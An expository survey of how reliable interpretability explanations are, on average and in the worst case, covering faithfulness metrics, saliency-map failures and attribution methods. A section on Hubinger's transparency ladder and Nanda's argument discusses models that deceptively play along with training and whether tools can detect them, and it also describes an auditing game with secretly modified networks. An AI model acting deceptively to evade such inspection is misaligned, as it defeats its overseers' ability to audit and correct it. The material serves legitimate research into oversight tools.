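# Worst-case and average-case reliability of interpretability methods, and their failures on ordinary models

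## What average-case and worst-case reliability mean for an explanation

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network takes an input (an image, a sentence, a row of bank records) as a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it in a series of layers, and produces an output such as a label or the next word of a text. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are the network's activations at that layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. It does this by adjusting millions or billions of internal settings called weights until the outputs fit the training data.

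Anyone who holds the weights already has every low-level causal fact about the network, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, but not an account that a person can follow. Interpretability methods try to supply one. A saliency map colours the pixels that mattered to an image classifier's output. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from the activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that a researcher claims carries out a given task. The word "explanation" covers all of these, along with any other output of an interpretability method that amounts to a claim about how a model works or why it gave an output.

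When such a claim is false, it can matter to a particular person. A US lender who refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that draws those reasons from a feature attribution, a score for how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the model's decision. An applicant who gets the wrong reasons will fix the wrong things, even if the procedure works for nearly everyone else.

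### Faithfulness and plausibility

Measuring how often an explanation is right requires first defining what it should be right about. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry about cases such as a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

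Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a system to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful. The system highlights parts of a text to explain a classifier's verdicts. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when the classifier is wrong. People who use it would do better at their task because they could recognize wrong verdicts by the highlighted punctuation, even though every highlight is false as a statement about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg also want human ratings kept out of faithfulness tests altogether, because a person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists the faithfulness of attributions and their usefulness to people as different dimensions with different tests.

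Testing an explanation's faithfulness therefore requires checking it against the model, usually by changing something and seeing whether the model responds as the explanation implies. The many versions of this check can disagree. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either of which is enough for the classifier to call it positive, and an explanation names only "superb". If every other word is deleted, the classifier still calls the review positive, so the explanation passes the sufficiency test. If only "superb" is deleted, the classification also stays the same because "wonderful" is still there, so the explanation fails the comprehensiveness test. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two criteria and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

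They also rewrite eight published criteria in a common form that specifies which altered copies of the input to compare, how to score the model's response to each, and how to combine the scores. Seven criteria take the mean, though two of those use only one altered copy, so there is nothing to average. The eighth takes a correlation, and none takes the maximum. So the score for a single explanation is usually already an average, before anyone averages over inputs.

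### The two standards

Suppose someone has chosen a measure. Write $d(x)$ for the disagreement between explanation and model on input $x$, scaled so that 0 means full agreement and 1 means the explanation is wholly wrong. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over inputs and $S$ a set of inputs. Then

$$\text{average-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\,d(x)\,], \qquad \text{worst-case error} = \max_{x \in S}\, d(x).$$

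Subtracting either from 1 gives a reliability score.

An explanation that is exactly right on 999,000 of a million equally likely inputs and wholly wrong on the other 1,000 has an average-case score of 0.999 and a worst-case score of 0. A second explanation that is off by 0.001 on every input scores 0.999 on both measures. A benchmark that reports only the mean gives both explanations the same score, although only the second is safe to rely on for any single input.

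The average error limits how many inputs can have a large error. If the mean error is 0.001, then at most 0.2 per cent of inputs can have an error of 0.5 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above 0.001. But the average doesn't show which inputs those are, or whether they have anything in common. The limit also holds only for the distribution $P$. If the 1,000 bad inputs come to make up a tenth of the model's inputs, the first explanation's average score falls to 0.9, even though the model and the explanation haven't changed. Its worst-case score stays the same. The worst-case error over $S$ equals the largest average-case error that any distribution on $S$ can produce, because a distribution may put all its weight on the worst input. A worst-case bound therefore also bounds the average error under every distribution shift that stays inside $S$.

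The worst-case standard is attractive because it covers every input, but this also makes it hard to verify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{47}$ different texts ten pieces long, so nobody can check them one by one. Random sampling may miss a rare failure, and the researcher Jacob Hilton notes in the talk *Low probability estimation* that such a failure could become much more common after a shift in the inputs.

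Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, build the dependence on the distribution into their definitions. Let $f(x)$ be the model's label for $x$ and $e(x)$ the explanation it comes with, for instance "savannah" and "contains a zebra". Their first measure, consistency, is the chance that another input with the same explanation also gets the same label:

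$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[\, f(x') = f(x) \;\big|\; e(x') = e(x) \,\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs that arise in use. Sufficiency, in their sense of the word, widens the comparison to every input that the explanation fits, including inputs for which the method gave some other explanation. If a photograph contains a zebra, it should get the label "savannah" even when its own explanation was "contains a baobab tree". The score for a whole system is the mean of either quantity over $\mu$.

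Suppose the classifier does not label zoo photographs "savannah", and one zebra photograph in a hundred comes from a zoo. The sufficiency of "contains a zebra" is then 0.99. On a website for zoo visitors, where nine in ten zebra photographs come from zoos, it falls to 0.1. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that users may have to assess faithfulness again in each new setting. Their own example is an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which might be fine in North America but would not be in Australia.

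Geiger and colleagues leave open the choice between mean and maximum. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when one causal model counts as a simplification of a more detailed one. In interpretability, the detailed model is the network, and the simpler one is the algorithm that a researcher believes the network carries out. To grade the fit, the researcher chooses a function that scores how closely the network's state, translated into the algorithm's terms, matches the state the algorithm predicts, a distribution over interventions (deliberate changes to the inputs or internal values), and a statistic that reduces all the scores to one number. The measure is average-case if that statistic is the expected value and worst-case if it is the maximum.

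They illustrate this with addition. The detailed model adds two whole numbers, while the simple one rounds both down to multiples of ten before adding them. For 12 and 13 the simple model gives 20, which matches the true sum, 25, rounded down to a multiple of ten. For 7 and 5 it gives 0, but the true sum, 12, rounds down to 10. The error is always 0 or 10, and it is 10 for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the expected error is 4.5 and the maximum is 10.

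This theory has used both statistics. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) defines the closeness of two models by the maximum over contexts, the background conditions for comparing them, but uses an expectation instead for probabilistic models. Experimenters mostly use the expectation. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is a mean over these swaps, the proportion in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

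When a problem is small enough to check every case, an average-case result can also be a worst-case result. Geiger and colleagues built a toy network by hand with 81 possible inputs and checked every swap in its domain, including more than half a million that draw on two source inputs at once. An average of 1 over all of these swaps means that none failed.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers statistical guarantees for interpretability scores. Each score is an expectation over a declared distribution of inputs and interventions, and the guarantee concerns how accurately an experiment has estimated that expectation. A stricter sense of "certified" requires a proved bound that holds for every member of a stated set.

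Explanations can meet a worst-case standard even if, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, every explanation departs from the model's reasoning on some input. They reason that an explanation is an approximation and so loses information, which by the pigeonhole principle means such inputs must exist. They conclude that searching for counterexamples is unproductive, since the search will always succeed, and they ask for graded measures instead. Their premise is fair, but the deviation may be small or fall outside the set $S$ that a user cares about. The explanation that is off by 0.001 everywhere deviates on all million inputs and still has an excellent worst-case score. One of their two proposed remedies, grading faithfulness separately for different regions of the input space, is close to choosing $S$ with care. Geiger and colleagues similarly suggest that, for safety reasons, some domains of inputs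 may need a perfectly faithful interpretation while others matter less.

### Inputs, parts and models

So far, the maximum has been over inputs. Claims about reliability can also range over two other things, so the phrase "worst-case guarantee" is ambiguous unless the writer says what it ranges over.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a robust circuit by a worst-case requirement over inputs alone, with the model and the circuit fixed. For every input in a stated region, typically all points within a small distance of some chosen examples, the circuit's output must stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output. The paper requires this because a circuit can match the network on any finite list of test points and stop matching after a slight change to one of them.

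The second range is the parts of one model. Auditors tend to ask whether a model contains anything of some kind X, such as a stored fact or a routine that switches on for certain users. Say a network has 10,000 units and a tool correctly describes all of them except the only one of kind X. The tool's average accuracy over parts is 99.99 per cent, but its answer to the auditor is wrong. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, say a useful guarantee would ensure that no disturbance confined to what the simplified description leaves out can change the behaviour of interest by more than some $\epsilon$. In their judgement, current tools offer no guarantees about what they miss.

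Third, a method may be right about one model and wrong about another. Jacovi and Goldberg allow that a method could be faithful for a model that judges film reviews and unfaithful for one that answers questions. This could also happen with two networks that differ only in their random seed, which is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes agreement across seeds among its tests. A researcher who validates a method on five models and applies it to a sixth relies on an average over models, usually without saying so.

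A claim can combine worst-case and average-case reliability. For example, "For every model in this family, the mean error on ordinary web text is below one per cent" is worst-case over models and average-case over inputs. It could be true even if the explanation of one model were wholly wrong on one document in two hundred.

### Hubinger's ladder

In AI safety, the best-known use of "worst-case" for interpretability concerns which parts of a model are understood. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger took it from an earlier post, *Automating Auditing* (2021), and built an eight-rung research ladder on it in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). Best-case transparency means picking a piece of a model, such as an attention head, and understanding what it does. Worst-case transparency means answering a question about the whole model, such as whether X exists anywhere in it. Hubinger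 expects progress on the lower rungs to speed up work on those that depend on them.

| Rung | Standard | What researchers must be able to do | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-case | Understand most of the important individual parts of a trained model | Most trained models |
| 2 | Best-case | Understand how and why those parts developed in training | Most trained models |
| 3 | Best-case | Train a model on a tool's readings of its parts and have the readings stay true | Most trained models |
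| 4 | Worst-case | Settle whether a given structure exists anywhere in a trained model | Non-deceptive |
| 5 | Worst-case | Follow how such properties arise in training | Non-deceptive |
| 6 | Worst-case | Train on readings about the whole model and have them stay true | Non-deceptive |
| 7 | Worst-case | Detect such properties and their origin in training | Deceptive as well |
| 8 | Worst-case | Train on those readings and have them stay true | Deceptive as well |

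Hubinger calls a model deceptive if it looks well-behaved because it is actively playing along with its training. Rung 4, "worst-case inspection transparency for non-deceptive models", excludes such models and covers only the non-deceptive ones that normal training would produce. It is still demanding, because the tool has to find structures that researchers can recognise on sight but have no test inputs to trigger. In 2022 Hubinger counted very little work at this level. One candidate was a method for locating facts inside the language model GPT, but it worked only for facts that the researchers already knew how to elicit.

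In practice, rung 4 depends on rung 1 because researchers who have never properly understood one part of a model can easily fool themselves about the whole. They can check a broad claim if they can trace it back to particular circuits. Hubinger acknowledges that the scheme has a gap, because someone with only rung-4 tools cannot tell whether a model is deceptive, and so cannot tell whether those tools apply to it.

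An average-case result counts every input or part in proportion to its weight in a distribution, while a best-case result covers only a part that somebody chose, often because it looked tractable. If a researcher explained one of a network's thousand attention heads perfectly and understood none of the others, that would be a best-case success, but the average over heads would be close to zero. Conversely, LIME, a popular attribution method, can score well on average agreement without anyone understanding a single component. It fits a simple model that imitates the network's outputs near a given input, so, as Geiger and colleagues observe, it gives identical explanations for two networks that behave identically but work differently inside.

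### When nobody is trying to fool the tool

The non-adversarial setting has two conditions. First, the model comes from ordinary training, nobody has built or altered it to defeat the tool used to examine it, and the model itself is not trying to evade that tool. Second, nobody has chosen the inputs by searching for cases where the tool goes wrong. The setting can still include rare inputs, distribution shift, and defects the model picked up by accident, such as reliance on a misleading pattern in its training data.

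Some cases fall just outside the non-adversarial setting. *Automating Auditing* describes a game in which one researcher secretly modifies a network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and a second researcher has to find the change using only interpretability tools. That model did not come from ordinary training, even if the first researcher made no effort to hide the change from any tool. A tester who adjusts an input step by step to make an explanation as wrong as possible is also working outside the non-adversarial setting. The errors this tester finds still count towards the worst-case error, because a maximum does not depend on how anyone found it, but they are weaker evidence about what a user will encounter in normal use.

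Calls for worst-case measures arose from concern about adversaries. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, reports that several interpretability methods became widely used because of persuasive case studies, but then did no better than random baselines in basic tests. It argues that catching the worst outcomes may require tests on models deliberately optimised to misbehave, and that such tests need measures of "worst-case rather than average-case explanation faithfulness". As an alternative, it suggests measuring faithfulness on high-risk inputs instead of the whole data distribution. This is a compromise, since it still takes an average, but over a smaller set. If the high-risk set in the earlier example held 2,000 inputs, including all 1,000 failures, the score would drop from 0.999 to 0.5, which is large enough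 to notice.

Researchers can apply the worst-case standard without an adversary. Cases with no adversary are a subset of all cases, so a tool's maximum error over all cases is at least as large as its maximum error over that subset. A large error on an ordinary model with an ordinary input is therefore enough to show that the tool lacks a worst-case guarantee against a model that is hiding something. Good performance on ordinary models leaves open whether the tool would work against such a model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argues similarly in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that even if models cannot deliberately disguise their thoughts, the errors built into the best current tools already prevent very confident conclusions. Some uses of interpretability may not need to meet the worst-case standard, since a method that is wrong on one input in a thousand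 may still be a good source of hypotheses.

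## Saliency maps that look right but do not track the model

Saliency maps are usually heat maps. If a classifier labels a photograph "junco" and the map highlights the bird, most people will accept the map because the bird is where a person would look. That makes the map plausible, but not necessarily faithful to the model. Since 2018 researchers have also tested faithfulness, and some of the methods that produce the most attractive maps did worst.

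### Four ways to draw a map

A classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Write $S(x)$ for the score of the label under examination on image $x$. The simplest map is the gradient,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The computer finds it by backpropagation: it starts at the score and works back through the layers, multiplying by each layer's own rate of change. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and the other methods try to tidy them up.

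Many image networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient backward through the network as usual, except that it discards any negative gradient at each ReLU. Suppose a pixel feeds two active ReLUs with equal strength, and one raises the score by 3 for each unit of brightness while the other lowers it by 3. The true gradient is 0 because the effects cancel, but guided backpropagation discards the negative one and gives 3.

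Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter $k$ in the last such layer produces a grid of responses $A^k$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over the $Z$ positions in each grid, uses the averages as weights, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

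It then stretches the result to the size of the image, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its values in the two images.

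### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't require knowing the correct map. They reasoned that if a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones in stages, working from the output layer towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of a training set and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images.

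Gradient and Grad-CAM maps passed because they changed in both tests. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation failed. In the first test, its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. In the second test, guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for explanations of a working classifier.

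With gradient × input, the outline of the bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling, although the signs of the scores had become random almost at once. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the network does, and the map shows a digit.

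Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps. The researchers show how this resemblance can arise in a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a flat patch of sky, the same pattern of ReLUs is active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some of them turn on or off, and the gradient changes. The map therefore traces edges even if the filter is random.

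Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, traced a weakness in the tests to the choice of images. If the image is a digit on a black background, a random network responds to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network responds to it because it needs the digit to classify the image. The two saliency maps should then look alike even if the method is perfect. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they mostly show one centred object.

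Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should use a part of the image that a random network would not single out. In one, they pasted together two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso on the trained network, but both halves on a random one. In another, the same picture contained a digit and a geometric shape, and the map highlighted whichever one the network had learned to classify. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

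This evidence consists of example pictures for a few small tasks, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model in general. The original finding still matters for anyone who uses guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs, where the picture can look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a method for explaining a model should depend on that model, but they doubt that passing the test means much. Researchers continue to run the test with this caveat. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which proposes a new family of attribution methods, randomises the last three layers of a network as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and acknowledges the test's shortcomings.

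### Images with an empty half

The plain gradient passed every test so far, but it does badly on images where the experimenters know which part matters. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli created a dataset of such images, BlockMNIST, for *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). Each image has two square blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a pattern of lines that is the same for both labels. Networks trained on these images reach 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changes almost none of their predictions, so they almost certainly rely on the digit.

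Gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks nevertheless highlight both halves of the image. The researchers repeated the experiment with the digit always on top, and the gradients of the same kinds of network highlighted only the digit. They conclude that the map for one image highlights places where the informative feature appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage.

They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified setting where each input is a row of $d$ blocks. One block in the first half carries the signal, and all the others contain only faint noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they show that some classifier of the kind training would settle on has a gradient that is exactly the same size in every block of the first half and zero in the second half. With ten blocks, the map gives equal weight to the block that decided the label and to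 four that contain only noise. This happens on every input in the distribution, so the average case is as bad as the worst case.

The gradient is correct as a derivative, since a small change in an empty block would change the score. But people usually read a saliency map as showing which pixels produced this particular output, and the gradient does not show that.

Adversarial training removes most of the problem. It trains a network on images altered slightly to cause mistakes, until the network resists such alterations. The gradients of networks trained this way marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues found a similar contrast on real photographs when they trained new networks on only the pixels that a map ranked highest, or only those it ranked lowest. For maps of ordinary networks on two of the four datasets, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy than the highest-ranked when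 less than 40 per cent of pixels were kept. For maps of adversarially trained networks, the highest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy. This second test is less direct than BlockMNIST because it depends on what a new network can learn from the pixels, rather than on what the original network used. But both tests suggest that gradient maps are least trustworthy on ordinarily trained models, which are the ones most people have.

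### Flaws that nobody suspects

People often use saliency maps to check whether a model relies on a shortcut. For example, a model might learn to read a tag printed on a hospital's X-rays instead of the bones. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps reveal such a shortcut to someone who isn't already looking for it.

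They planted one of three signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in every training image of one class. The datasets were hand X-rays for judging bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They called a model defective if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time and sound if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time. They then compared maps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

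| Maps compared (bone-age X-rays, hospital tag) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective model on tagged images, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Defective and sound models, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Defective and sound models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.75 |

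The maps mark the tag when the model uses it (first row), but they mark it almost as strongly when the model ignores it (second row). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and no attribution method reliably exposed it, even when the researchers knew it was there.

The last row represents a user who has never thought of tags and looks only at images without them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give this user no clear warning. For guided backpropagation, this conclusion follows from the number, since the defective model's maps look much like the sound model's. The values for the other two methods, 0.37 and 0.39, are harder to interpret. The maps differ, but a real user has no sound model to compare with and wouldn't know what the difference meant.

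The same researchers also ran an experiment in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Among people who saw SmoothGrad maps and had no warning about shortcuts, the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 3 for the defective one. People who saw only predictions gave both a median of 4. So the maps lowered confidence in the defective model, but not enough for people to reject it. When people who saw SmoothGrad maps were also warned, their median for the defective model was still 3. The only group to reject the defective model, with a median of 2, had both a warning and a different tool, which measures how much a model depends on concepts that the user names in advance.

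Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see in them. They first objected to the similarity measure, which in a toy example barely distinguished an ideal explainer (0.991) from one that produced pure noise (0.996). They proposed replacing the human viewer with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 defective and 100 sound models. They used heat maps from 70 of each to train a classifier to recognise the defective models, then tested it on heat maps from the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

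Using Integrated Gradients maps, the classifier was 72 to 83 per cent accurate on one set of simple shapes and 99 to 100 per cent accurate on another. On the second set, it was about as accurate for images that had no planted signal and came from classes the signal had never accompanied. People would see nothing unusual in those maps.

This is good evidence that the information exists, at least for small models of simple shapes. It is weaker evidence that anyone could use it to find a flaw they didn't suspect, because the classifier learned from 70 models that all had the flaw. It also doesn't show that the maps are faithful, because a heat map can help diagnose a model while being wrong about which pixels mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model it explains is wrong, would also do well on a test like this.

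### The same method on average and at its worst

All of these experiments use ordinary images and summarise the results with averages or examples. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measures both a worst-case quantity and an average-style one for the same methods. Both are defined over the slightly altered copies of an image that lie within a fixed small distance of it and that the model still classifies correctly. The worst-case quantity is the largest difference between the original map and the map for any of these copies. The average-style quantity is the share of copies with a misleading map, defined as one whose correlation with the original map is below 0.4.

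They answer the first question with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 altered copies, keeps those whose maps have changed most, recombines and mutates them, and repeats this 500 times. The search may miss a worse case, so its result is not a certificate. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it found a map difference about 70 times as large as the largest found by random sampling with the same number of samples.

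Estimating how often misleading maps occur is hard because they can be too rare to appear in any feasible sample. Huang and colleagues use subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. They estimate how often the correlation falls below a mild threshold, then how often it falls below a stricter one among the copies that fell below the first, and so on. Five steps with a probability of 0.1 each give an estimate of one in 100,000 without drawing millions of samples.

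On a large ImageNet classifier, the search lowered the correlation to 0.16 for gradient × input and 0.23 for Grad-CAM, averaged over 20 images, so the two methods are about equally bad by the worst-case measure. However, the average natural logarithm of the probability was −4.6 for gradient × input, or about one copy in 100, and −98.7 for Grad-CAM, or about one in $10^{43}$. On this evidence, a user could reasonably prefer Grad-CAM if the concern is random camera noise, but has little reason to prefer either method if the concern is an attacker.

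An average of logarithms can hide a few images with frequent failures among many with almost none. The simulation stops at −100, so an average of −50 could mean that nearly all maps are misleading around ten of the images and almost none are around the other ten. Grad-CAM's average is too close to −100 for this to have happened. Even if 19 images were at −100, the twentieth would be at −74.5, which is still a failure rate of less than one in $10^{32}$.

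A bigger limitation is that Huang and colleagues compare maps with one another, not with the model. An edge detector would score very well on their measure, because slight noise barely changes the edges in a photograph. They partly address this with a second search, which looks for altered copies that the model misclassifies although the map stays the same. Grad-CAM does worse than gradient × input on this test. The search found misclassified copies whose Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.94 with the original, against 0.46 for gradient × input, so the Grad-CAM maps showed almost no sign that the model's answer had changed.

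Adversarial training also helped in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, it raised the lowest correlation the search found from 0.02 to 0.25, but the model's accuracy on new images fell from 88 to 70 per cent.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No method has performed best in all recent tests. The clearest evidence comes from *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), in which Siegel, Cole and colleagues worked with about 45,000 brain scans. They trained networks to predict measurements of single brain regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. Brain measurements tend to rise and fall together, so a network could estimate one region's size from another's. To prevent this, they removed from each measurement the part that could be predicted from the rest of the brain. When they deleted the target region from the scans, a network's ability to predict the corrected measurement dropped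 to about zero, so any map that marked some other region was wrong.

Grad-CAM, which had passed the 2018 tests and is among the most popular methods in brain imaging, often failed to find the right region. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backward through the network, marked large areas irrelevant to the task. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, but on ImageNet photographs it did worse than the other two. Siegel and colleagues attribute this reversal to designers tuning methods for photographs, which have sharp edges and distinct objects.

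SmoothGrad may also have succeeded because Siegel and colleagues had aligned all the scans to a standard brain. This put the caudate nucleus in roughly the same place every time, like the digit in the version of BlockMNIST where gradients worked. Alignment can't fully explain the success, because SmoothGrad also did best at locating white-matter lesions, which differ from patient to patient, though its maps of individual patients were less sharp for lesions.

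Other medical results show how much a saliency method's performance depends on the test used. In *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of prostate tissue, maps from the Grad-CAM family agreed best with the areas pathologists had marked. This agreement measures plausibility, and it doesn't conflict with the brain results because a model may not use the areas a pathologist would. A 2026 review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, notes that Grad-CAM is common in research on tissue images but may highlight background or imaging artefacts, and that its faithfulness can vary between datasets.

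Even tests that check the map against the model can give different results depending on how they remove parts of the image. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a breast-MRI classifier built on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines them using a mechanism called attention. They removed patches in the order the map ranked them and tracked how fast the model's confidence fell, so a lower score means a better map. When they replaced patches with an extreme black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, almost the same as the 0.355 for a random ranking. When they instead blocked the patches inside the attention mechanism, using the same maps and model, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. Black patches probably hid this difference because they look so unlike the training data that they disrupt the model wherever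 they are placed. Blocking attention is the better test, but someone who used only black patches would have concluded that the maps were nearly worthless.

Scores based on overlap with an object have a similar problem. They require a cut-off above which a pixel counts as highlighted, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that for small objects the ranking of methods reverses at cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5.

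Larger models haven't solved the problem either. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million weights, using five attribution methods on chest X-rays and photographs of pets. In most comparisons, the maps of larger networks matched the expert-marked regions no better than those of smaller ones. Some models predicted well while their maps missed the marked region almost completely. These results don't show whether the map was wrong or the model was using a shortcut, an ambiguity that Siegel and colleagues worked hard to remove.

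Some developers now use saliency maps to train models as well as to inspect them. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rewards a vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images, when its saliency maps line up with the relevant part of the image. This is an attempt at the third rung of Hubinger's ladder, but training could improve the maps without changing what the model uses. The paper includes a check that doesn't involve maps. Noise added to the foreground lowered the trained model's accuracy more than the original model's, and noise added to the background lowered it less, so on average the model had come to rely more on the foreground.

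## Attributions that add up to the output and still mislead

A saliency map ranks the pixels of an image, but the numbers behind the ranking often have no agreed meaning. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the best-known attribution methods, define each feature's score as its share of the model's output, so that the shares add up to the whole. A user can still get the wrong answer to their question from scores that add up correctly, so this property alone is not enough reason to trust them.

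### How the methods divide the output

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to correct a fault in the plain gradient. Take a model with one feature, whose output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the slope is 0, so the gradient gives the feature no credit, even though the output would be 0 if the feature were 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight line from the baseline $x'$, here 0:

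$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing the features one at a time, and crediting each with the change in the expected output when its value becomes known. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. If there are $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, the score of feature $i$ is

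$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Both methods satisfy two axioms. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, or the average baseline output if the baseline is a distribution:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')].$$

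Linearity requires that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. For a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$, Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP both give feature $j$ the score $g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X'_j)]$. In a linear model, this is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, which seems a reasonable score.

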